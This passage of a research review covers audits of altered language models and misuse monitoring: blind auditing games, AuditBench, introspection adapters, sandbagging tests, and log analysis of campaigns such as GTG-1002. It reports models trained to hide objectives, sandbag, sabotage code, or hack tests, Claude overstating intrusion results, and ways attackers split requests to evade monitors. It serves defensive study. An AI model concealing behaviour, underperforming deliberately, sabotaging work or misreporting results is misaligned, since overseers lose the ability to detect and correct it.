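The model poisoned afterwards is the closer parallel to a fine-tuning audit, but the result there is weak, since someone guessing at random would get at least seven out of ten right about 17% of the time. Goworek and colleagues do not regard it as good evidence of skill. The 10 out of 10 is unlikely to be luck, but all ten runs used the same poisoned model. That model had also been trained separately from the clean one, so the two differed far more than a base model and its fine-tuned version would. Even Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight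 model, picked out the poisoned model in 23 of the 28 runs it finished.

Astra's explanations were wrong even when its choice was right. For the model poisoned throughout training, it found rare tokens that had been trained in one model and apparently never used in the other, and took these for the trigger. They were more likely a by-product of the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. For the model poisoned afterwards, it mostly concluded that the extra training had taught the model to stop early. It never identified the keyword or described the harmful behaviour in these tests.

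The results for adapters were similar. Astra did better than chance at spotting an adapter that always lied or tried to scam the user, though the test had only two such adapters and two harmless ones. It could not identify what the malicious adapters did. It did no better than chance at spotting backdoored adapters, which inserted malicious links or refused to help when a keyword appeared.

The team's experiments with game-playing networks suggest why. Astra named the game correctly in every run when given the networks from the original MIT work. On new games, it could identify from the first layer where objects appeared on the board, which a person can also see in a simple heat map. It mostly failed to identify the rules, such as which action hits a mole in Whac-A-Mole. An auditor looking for a backdoor needs the equivalent of the rules, namely what the model does and under what condition.

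These tests probably understate what a frontier model could do in a real audit, where it could run code, compute singular vectors and question the suspect model. Goworek and colleagues mention recent reports of agents succeeding at comparable audits, but those agents either used Python or worked on much smaller networks. Astra was also told that one of the two models was poisoned. An auditor usually has a single suspect model that is probably harmless, and the experiment did not measure how often Astra would call such a model poisoned.

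## Blind tests of auditors on altered models

Most researchers who tested weight-reading methods knew what they were looking for, sometimes down to the exact word, but an auditor examining a stranger's model doesn't know what to look for. A blind test, also called an auditing game, recreates the auditor's position. One team alters a model, and another team has to find the alteration without knowing what it is or, in some games, whether there is one.

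A benchmark of known cases shows whether a method responds to the kinds of harm its designers had in mind, but not whether an auditor would think to use the method or believe the result. A blind test covers these steps too, and it stops auditors from choosing a threshold after seeing the answers.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Later tests build on one by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training, and to hide that it did so. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

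Four attempts, three of them successful, are too few to estimate reliably how often such an audit would work. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to over 99%. More rounds would narrow it, but people who have learned the answer can't take part again, and expert auditors are scarce and vary in skill.

For these reasons, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) had auditing agents replay the game. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Pooling findings had a similar benefit in Egler and colleagues' audits of fine-tuning jobs.

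The agents succeeded largely because they had interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into readable concepts, and a search tool for the training data. These tools may not be as important for human teams. Anthropic notes that agents sometimes fail where a person wouldn't, for instance by losing track of a long investigation. The company also developed and tested its agents on the same game, so the 42% figure may be too favourable.

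### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench gives auditing agents many more targets, with 56 altered versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, some models slightly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give uncritical feedback only to Anthropic researchers.

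Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. They taught the behaviour through conversations that demonstrate it or through 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The resulting models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further on conversations in which the model did not reveal it. For half of the models, this second stage also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour.

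The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from October 2025. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most tests it had one other tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them described the true behaviour. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
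| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. In text completion, the suspect model continues raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer. Each tool moves the model away from the ordinary exchanges in which it learned to conceal the behaviour.

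These tools didn't help on their own, because the agent used them rarely or badly. In the scaffolded versions, a second model wrote a varied set of inputs, ran the suspect model on all of them and returned the results to the agent. The gain therefore came largely from testing a wider range of inputs.

### Why the training method mattered

Success depended about as much on how the researchers had trained the suspect model as on which tool the agent used. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the model had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2% when the model had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger concealment training. In this harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse.

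The difference is clearest for scaffolded text completion, which succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits in the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% in the other two groups. This may be because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour produces similar text when it continues a passage.

Another, deeper reason may be that a model can learn to do something without learning to describe it. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) point out in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that before any concealment training, the document-trained models readily described their behaviour, whereas the demonstration-trained models rarely did. An auditor who asks such a model about itself may get a false answer even if the model has no tendency to conceal anything.

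A customer who wants a model to comply with harmful requests will usually supply examples of compliance, not documents that describe a compliant model. The harder half of AuditBench is therefore probably the better guide to how well audits of fine-tuning jobs would detect misuse.

### Why useful evidence may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce evidence of the hidden behaviour without improving the audit. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

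The first is that agents made little use of some tools. Those given the unscaffolded text-completion tool did not use it at all in two thirds of their audits. When agents prefilled the model's response, they often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

Tools can also distract the auditing agents. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the suspect model about a third as often as agents with no extra tool, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

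The agents sometimes had relevant evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. An interpretability tool showed internal activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. The Petri summaries described this escalation directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

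Some tools did improve the agent's success rate. On one version of a model biased against AI regulation, the agent identified the bias in one of 16 audits with ordinary chat, eight with the interpretability tool and 15 with scaffolded prefilling. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 would probably make better use of the same evidence, so the gap may be smaller with current models.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

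Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, try to close this gap by having the suspect model state the hypothesis itself. An introspection adapter is a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune many copies of one base model, each with a behaviour that they can describe in a sentence, such as downplaying fire risks.
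2. They attach one new adapter to every copy in turn and ask about unusual habits. Training changes only this adapter. Its objective is to make the true description of each copy's behaviour as probable as possible, averaged over all the copies and questions.
3. They apply the adapter to copies that they held back from the second step, and a judge model scores its answers for accuracy. Further training makes accurate answers more likely and invented ones less likely.
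4. An auditor attaches the finished adapter to a suspect model with the same base model and asks similar questions.

Because one adapter has to serve every copy, it must draw on differences between the copies rather than memorise a single description. Even a very small adapter, attached to one layer of a 14-billion-weight model, achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already contains the information and that light prompting is enough to bring it out.

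On AuditBench, an agent with the introspection adapter succeeded in 59% of audits. The researchers compare this with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool (one that reads or changes the model's internal activity). However, AuditBench reports 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, which would reduce the adapter's lead to about one percentage point.

#### Nine covertly altered models

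In a second test, closer to misuse, Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that answered harmful requests in encoded form but behaved normally with plain text. The adapter's training had included no encoded text and no models trained to stop refusing. Another model condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses about each suspect model, and the researchers repeated this five times for each model. At least one guess was right in 26 of the 45 trials (57.8%), and the method detected the change at least once in seven of the nine models.

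The adapter's output showed that the model would comply with harmful requests, but never included the encoding. That may be enough for a provider deciding whether to release a model, but an investigator looking for the harmful conversations in the interaction logs would still have to work out how the customer had disguised them.

The adapter was also better at identifying behaviours than the purpose behind them. The researchers applied it to a reconstruction of the model from the 2025 game, which had 52 related behaviours. It identified 16 of these, compared with two for the same model without the adapter, but it never identified the model's aim of pleasing a reward model.

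#### False reports

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that introspection adapters have a high false positive rate. When a model has none of the behaviours used in the adapter's training, the adapter tends to report some of them anyway, especially with the unaltered base model. The researchers give no result for harmless models in the test of encoded requests, so the false positive rate that accompanies the 57.8% is unknown. The method also gets five guesses per model, which raises its chance of being right, but a provider could hardly block a customer because one guess in five mentioned harmful compliance.

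Training the adapter on more harmless models might reduce false reports, but it could also make it miss more. In one comparison, adding harmless models to the training set lowered the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that training on so many harmless models made the adapter less likely to report harm. The method may be better suited to helping an auditor check an existing suspicion. When they also trained an adapter to answer yes-or-no questions, it was right over 90% of the time about whether a model had a given behaviour.

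### Questioning a copy of the suspect model

Prasanna and colleagues seek the same kind of disclosure by training a clean student model to imitate the suspect model's answers to ordinary chat questions. They hope that the student will learn the hidden behaviour faster than it learns to conceal it. The transfer appears to be largely subliminal, because removing every answer that openly showed the behaviour made no significant difference.

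Fourteen of the document-trained AuditBench models were tested with three standing instructions, which encouraged disclosure to different degrees. Under these instructions, the original models revealed their behaviour in an average of 4%, 7% and 22% of answers, and the students in 16%, 40% and 65%. The student figures use each student's highest rate at any point in training, since some students revealed their behaviour less often as training went on.

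The extra disclosures helped an auditor that didn't know the hidden behaviour. Prasanna and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three randomly chosen answers and asked it to name the behaviour or say that there was none. With the instruction that most encouraged disclosure, Claude identified at least the topic in 78% of cases when the answers came from student models and in 38% when they came from the original models.

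This study also tested whether the method falsely flags harmless models. A student model trained on an unaltered model's answers claimed each of 12 of the 14 behaviours in at most 1.5% of its answers. It claimed each of the other two, which concern self-promotion and emotional attachment, in up to 16.5%. The clean model had already claimed them in 6.5% and 9% of its answers before training, so the questions caused most of these false reports.

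The gains were much smaller when the student and the suspect model had different base models, or when the suspect model had received the stronger concealment training. A hosted provider can avoid the first problem because it has the base model, but it can't control how a customer trains the suspect model. The study did not include the demonstration-trained models.

### Finding abilities that a model conceals

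Some audits measure what a model can do rather than how it tends to behave. For example, a developer may test before release whether a model could help with hacking or weapons research. A model that performs below its ability on such a test is said to be sandbagging. A malicious developer could train a model to sandbag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a game with outside partners to see whether auditors would notice.

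In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two performed below their ability unless the input contained a secret signal, and three were harmless. The red team also gave some models odd but innocent habits, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team had three or four members and 160 person-hours for the first phase. They could read transcripts, try different prompts, examine internal activity and compare each model with a small reference model known to be harmless. In the second phase, they had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models.

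The table shows how probable the blue team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

Under the game's rules, the blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. The auditors' percentages probably overstate their confidence, because the rules rewarded confident answers.

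#### What failed

Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's mistakes looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model. The harmless models seemed more suspicious than Cedar. Yew was a copy of the reference model with inactive layers added to make it look larger, so the auditors expected more from it and mistook its ordinary failures for sandbagging.

Changing the prompts worked no better. The blue team expected a sandbagging model to improve more than a harmless one under a well-chosen prompt, but several harmless models improved as much or more. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a poor guide to normal behavior.

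The blue team had one good clue in the first phase. Probes they had trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks. But the probes also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and the auditors had no reliable way to tell the two signals apart, so they gave the probes little weight and cleared Cedar.

#### What worked

In phase two, the auditors trained a model on a single correct solution to a task and measured how much its score rose. Cedar improved strongly across tasks, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The auditors ran out of time before they could train Yew or try the method on the hacking tasks, where Oak was sandbagging. When the researchers trained Oak on a hacking task after the game, its score rose by 35 percentage points.

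Training on other tasks had not exposed Oak, so an auditor needs a correct solution to the kind of task the model is deliberately failing. Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and the blue team continued to suspect it. Taylor and colleagues therefore consider this training more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. A developer could train a copy of a model this way and test it to learn what the model can do, without deciding whether the original was sandbagging.

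Shenoy and colleagues later tried an introspection adapter on the same two sandbagging models. With the adapter, 33.0% of answers contained a claim of some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that did not sandbag. The details were usually wrong and resembled the adapter's training examples. The researchers had no harmless models built on the same base model as controls, and they say an incidental similarity to the training examples could explain the difference.

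### When the altered model doesn't hide

The auditor did better in a blind test at Anthropic, but the task was easier. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but didn't train them to evade an audit. The test also included two harmless models.

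An auditing agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human researcher then had two hours to judge all five models. He classified each one correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for the sabotaging models and below 50% for the harmless ones.

The agent's own report identified only one of the three sabotaging models. The agent had flagged nearly all the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but it left these findings out of its overall summary, and the two models' average scores were similar to those of the harmless models. All five models misbehaved erratically, which obscured a few clear cases of sabotage. The researcher found these cases by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A provider that sees only an average score for each model could make the same mistake as the agent.

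### What each kind of access adds

The games gave mixed results on whether white-box access helps. Interpretability tools were key for the agents that replayed the 2025 game. In AuditBench, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the easiest group of models. They made almost no difference for demonstration-trained models with the milder concealment training, and they lowered the rate by three or four percentage points for both groups of models with the stronger concealment training.

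One practical reason is that the raw output of white-box tools is long and noisy. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter it in several stages before an agent could use it. In the sandbagging game, the auditors similarly couldn't tell which probe readings to trust.

Access to the weights seems to help most when the auditor can use it to train something. The AISI team finally identified Cedar this way, and introspection adapters also rely on training. But the adapter's narrow lead on AuditBench suggests that a wide search with black-box tools can do nearly as well, at least when the suspect model has learned from documents. The black-box tools still require the auditor to control the format of the input, which a chat window does not allow. A provider hosting the model has this control, but a regulator with an ordinary customer account may not.

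These comparisons may favour white-box methods. Under the rules of the sandbagging game, the red team could train models to defeat black-box detectors but not white-box ones. The concealment training in AuditBench also targeted what the models said, not their internal activity. An attacker who knew which white-box tool an auditor used might be better at evading it.

### How far the results carry over to misuse

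The games differ in how many models they included and in whether the auditor had to clear any harmless ones.

| Test | Altered models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues' game | 1 | 0 |
| AuditBench | 56 | 0 |
| Introspection adapter, encoded requests | 9 | 0 |
| AISI sandbagging game | 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic saboteur game | 3 | 2 |

The agent in AuditBench was told to identify a planted behaviour, so it knew there was something to find, and ten guesses were reasonable. A provider with thousands of mostly harmless jobs needs a single verdict on each, and the AuditBench results don't show how often the agent would accuse a harmless model. The two games that included harmless models had only five in total. Auditors wrongly suspected all three in the first phase of one game and neither of the two in the other. The red team had designed some of those three to look suspicious,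 so the rate of false accusations for ordinary customers could be anywhere between the two results.

Most of the altered models also had one fairly distinct behaviour that their makers had deliberately trained into them. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than changes that emerge gradually in a larger training run. A customer could likewise mix a small amount of harmful training into a large, legitimate job.

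In other respects, the games may be harder than an audit for misuse. Their auditors had to consider anything from flattery to a bias against regulation, whereas a provider mainly wants to know whether a model will help with a short list of serious harms. A provider that hosts fine-tuning also has the customer's training file. The AuditBench agent had no access to training data, but searching such data was important to agents' success when they replayed the 2025 game. In Egler and colleagues' experiments, too, an agent with the training file did far better than one that could only question the models.

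Human judgement was decisive in the saboteur game, but people are too slow to audit every job. The first phase of the sandbagging game took 32 person-hours per model. At that rate, 10,000 fine-tuning jobs would take 320,000 person-hours, or roughly 160 people working full time for a year. A provider would have to use agents for most audits and have people review only the cases the agents flag. In the saboteur game, a person who looked only at the models flagged in the agent's report would have missed two of the three saboteurs.

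## What interaction logs reveal in deployed services

Interaction logs can record actual misuse, whereas questioning a suspect model before release shows what it might do. A customer who has passed every earlier check must still send requests to the hosted model to use it, and the provider can read those requests and the model's answers if it keeps them.

### How providers monitor use

The first layer is a live classifier, a model that scores messages as they pass and can block an answer before the user sees it. It has to run while the user waits, so it usually checks only the current conversation.

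Later review looks for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic published an early system for this in 2024, and Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating the task that the user wanted done.
2. A program turns each summary into a vector, so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together, and sorts the vectors into groups.
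3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a description.
4. The system arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse.

Clio put 94% of 19,476 invented conversations with known topics into the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is little reason to skip this kind of review.

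Clio found one large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff examined the accounts, concluded that somebody was running them together, and removed them. Investigators can link accounts through shared payment methods, internet addresses, synchronised timing and the technical data attached to each request. Anthropic took no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone, because a group may include innocent users.

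Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's live classifiers. They had a model rate a random sample of conversations for concern and compared its ratings with the classifiers' flags, group by group. The two agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers flagged only 60% of the conversations in a group about extreme sexual and violent fiction, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play. The classifiers also wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, so these figures measure disagreement between two automated systems. A missed flag also doesn't mean the user got a harmful answer, since the model they were using may have refused.

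Clio needs many similar conversations to form a group, so it is poorly suited to finding one person who makes a single, very dangerous request. An analyst who finds no suspicious group cannot conclude that there was no misuse.

### A misused model or an altered one

Harmful text may appear in a log because a user talked an ordinary model into helping, or because fine-tuning produced a model that helps anyone who asks. A provider would ban the user in the first case and withdraw the model in the second.

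An account's history is mainly evidence about the user. Someone who keeps returning to the same harmful subject and rewords each request after a refusal is probably trying to misuse the model, even if the model always refuses. To learn about the model, a provider can run the logged requests through the base model and compare the answers. Suppose a log contains 1,000 harmful requests, of which the tuned model refused 40%, and the base model refuses 95% of the same requests. The requests are identical, so fine-tuning is the likely cause of the gap. If the base model also refuses only 40%, users have probably found wording that gets past both models' refusals.

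Harmful answers to innocent questions from unconnected users would also suggest a problem with the model itself. A backdoored model might show neither sign until someone used the trigger.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports that automated monitors misinterpret refusals and flag them. A refusal suggests that the user is suspicious but the safeguard is working, so a high number of flags on a tuned model doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong with the model.

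Logs held by an intermediary may name the wrong model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. An auditor with only those customers' records would have attributed Claude's behaviour to Kimi.

The next three cases come from Anthropic's own reports and involve users of its ordinary models. They are evidence of how well a provider can find misuse by users, but none involves a provider discovering a harmful fine-tuned model from its logs.

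### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. The company attributes the group to the Chinese state and calls it GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets and a handful of confirmed break-ins.

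At its peak, the traffic included thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type them. Claude also received far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining something to a reader. Anthropic estimated from these patterns that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own.

The content was less revealing because the operators had divided the work into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, and they claimed to work for security companies testing defences. According to the company, the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. A smaller or slower operation with the same content might have lasted longer.

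Investigators took ten days to map the campaign and banned accounts as they found them. The company's report gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how long the attackers were active before anyone noticed.

The logs were also an unreliable record of what had happened. Claude often overstated its results, and it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. An investigator who believed its messages would have counted too many successful intrusions. Anthropic could see only how the attackers used Claude, not their other tools or what happened to the access they apparently handed to other teams.

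### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but a competitor can also use it to copy a model without permission. Anthropic treats unauthorised copying as a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 13 million by MiniMax. That is an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

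A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and was not suspicious on its own. The pattern became clear only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The DeepSeek accounts had shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. Metadata from the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their services, which helped with attribution.

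Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but gives no starting date for any of the three campaigns. Its counts also rest on data that outsiders can't inspect. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three companies had responded publicly. According to Just Security, OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee, which makes the general pattern more credible but doesn't verify Anthropic's numbers.

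The copying continued after it was detected. In its September report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of it, including the original three. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

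### A research platform behind a zero-retention service

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that could help develop vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous. Although the classifier blocked every related exchange, investigators pursued the case because of its subject and because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

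Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform sent traffic through a service with zero data retention, which means nobody stores the conversations for later review. Its developers also used resold and fake accounts outside that service to build it, which presumably gave investigators more conversations to review.

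Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator was back within days. The platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero retention. Investigators could not establish what the scientists intended, and the company says it does not claim they meant harm. It also doesn't say how long the platform had been running before May.

In this case, the blocked request was a useful lead. A provider that had only counted the block as a classifier success would have missed the platform behind the request.

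### Why threat reports give no detection rate

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many harmful cases monitoring missed as well as how many it caught. Threat reports cover only the cases caught, and often only some of them. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but these could be nearly all the offenders on its service or a small fraction of them. Its September 2026 report covers an even narrower selection because the company chose the most notable and novel cases.

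The same gap makes trends hard to interpret. In February, Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, and it later counted over 12.1 million in 14 days of July. The published figures are consistent with either DeepSeek copying far more in the summer or investigators getting better at recognising its accounts.

A provider could estimate what it misses by planting test cases. A separate team would open ordinary accounts, carry out simulated misuse and record how many of its cases the monitoring staff found without being warned. Then

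estimated detection rate = planted cases found / planted cases

estimated total = real cases found / estimated detection rate

Suppose the staff found 20 of 50 planted cases. The estimated detection rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 55%. If that rate also applied to the 832 banned accounts, the true number of offending accounts would be about 2,080, with an interval of roughly 1,500 to 3,150.

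The main weakness of testing log audits with planted cases is the assumption that these are as hard to find as real misuse. Testers can only simulate misuse they have thought of, and an afternoon's test on one account gives little evidence of whether an audit would catch a campaign that runs for months across thousands of accounts. A provider would have to plant long, scattered campaigns as well as single bad requests. It would also have to plant harmless cases that look suspicious, to measure false positives.

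A provider can estimate how many abusive accounts it misses, without planting test cases, by comparing two methods of detection. Suppose classifiers identify 60 abusive accounts and investigators, working separately, identify 40, with 12 accounts on both lists. The classifiers found 12 of the investigators' 40, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all abusive accounts, the total is 60 / 0.3 = 200. The two lists together contain 88 accounts, so both methods missed about 112. Both methods probably catch careless offenders most easily, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of the total too low.

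### Monitors that remember a user's earlier requests

In controlled studies, researchers create the harmful cases themselves, so they know the total number, which is unknown in deployed services. Many of these studies examine harmful tasks that a user has split into harmless-looking requests, as happened in the GTG-1002 campaign.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a set of questions on dangerous biology and cybersecurity. They kept only questions that well-guarded models refused and weak unguarded models got wrong, so that a user would gain from the stronger model's help. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions survived. A monitor then had to tell requests derived from these questions apart from those derived from similar questions that models normally answer.

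Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, did little better than chance at classifying the divided requests one at a time, with an AUROC of 0.60. Its AUROC was 0.71 for more direct attempts to get around a model's refusals. Further training on examples of each kind raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89 respectively, so the divided requests remained harder to recognise.

The researchers next had the monitor score every request and save each user's most suspicious ones, up to 30, however old they are. A model then reads the saved requests together and decides whether the user is harmful. Reading only the latest requests works badly because harmless messages soon push the harmful ones out of view. In tests on histories of 10 to 400 requests, this method raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.79 with Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model.

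The larger model's gain suggests that memory helps most when the monitor can reason about how the requests fit together. But false positives rose sharply for every monitor when a user's harmful requests were scattered among many harmless ones. The design also requires the provider to trace all the requests to one person.

#### Counting components instead of judging intent

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much splitting requests across separate conversations helps a user with a harmful goal. They tested nine models on two goals, one involving phishing and the other a physical weapon, and counted a run as successful if it produced at least half of the necessary components. The success rate was 18.7% when the user asked for everything at once, 26% when the requests came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each request went to a new conversation. Two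 of the models showed no meaningful increase.

Their proposed monitor ignores what users say about their purpose and records what they have obtained. Experts first list the components of each harmful goal. After every conversation, the monitor writes a 1 for each component that the user obtained and a 0 for the rest, then combines the result with the user's earlier record. With five components, three conversations might give

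10000 OR 10010 OR 01000 = 11010

The user now has three of the five components. Repeated or harmless conversations add nothing to the record, so they can't lower the share of components the user has. The monitor flags the user when that share passes a threshold the provider chooses.

Isak and Dressman compared this design with two others on 336 scenarios, drawn partly from real ChatGPT conversations. A monitor that condensed each user's history into a summary became less accurate as harmless conversations diluted the evidence. A record of components has a different weakness because it never shrinks. After a year of legitimate work, the record of a web developer who builds login pages and writes code for sending emails may contain many of the components of a phishing kit. The component-based monitor also can't recognise a kind of harm that the experts left off the list, and the researchers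 assumed that a user would not switch accounts.

#### Looking across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works without information about which accounts belong together. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A program then turns the request and its context into a vector and assigns it to the nearest group of earlier requests, or starts a new group if none is close. When the highest scores in a group add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reads those requests together.

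Suppose five accounts each send a request with a score of 0.4. A monitor that flags individual requests above 0.8 would pass all five. If the requests fall into one group, their scores add up to 2.0, which may be enough to prompt a closer look. Comparing a new request with the centre of each group is also much faster than comparing it with every stored record.

The researchers tested this on difficult exercises from computer-security competitions, which stood in for real attacks. An ordinary monitor caught almost all attacks carried out in a single conversation, at a false positive rate of 5% per session, but only about 20% of attacks split across accounts. The new monitor detected these split attacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary one, and about 99% of requests were not noticeably delayed.

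The simulated traffic contained 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the new monitor's advantage narrowed as the harmless traffic grew very large. Harmful conversations presumably make up a far smaller share of traffic on a commercial service, so monitoring faces the same base-rate problem there as audits of fine-tuning jobs do. The experiments therefore give stronger support for combining weak evidence across accounts than for any particular error rate in practice.

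Brown and colleagues also let a team with full knowledge of the monitor spend two months attacking it, and used the results to improve it. The monitor turned out to catch ordinary attempts to get around refusals too, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt on several accounts.

A monitor may correctly flag a record as harmful without showing an investigator where the harm took place. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* found that monitors that examined an AI agent's actions could separate harmful records from harmless ones. On divided tasks, however, their first flag fell in the part where the harm took place in only 33% to 50% of harmful cases. The records were synthetic, so real ones might be easier or harder to monitor. A flag in the wrong part could still lead to a ban but would be less useful for stopping an attack in time.

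### What is missing from the logs

Monitoring that draws on past interactions requires stored logs. A live classifier can in principle run under a zero-retention contract because it needs no archive, but later review can't. Tamkin and colleagues excluded trusted organisations with such contracts from Clio, even in safety investigations.

Short retention leaves a smaller gap. The 30-day default in one of OpenAI's main interfaces would cover a ten-day investigation like the one into GTG-1002, if detection came quickly. But an investigator who discovered a three-month campaign on its last day would have records of only the final month, unless the provider had kept earlier flagged records longer.

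Logs also don't always show who sent a request. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, mixing the campaign's traffic with that of the keys' owners. A monitor that keeps a history for each user would have combined the attacker's requests with the owner's and might have attributed the attack to the owner. Resellers cause a similar problem. In another case, Anthropic found a single account serving more than a dozen unrelated customers.

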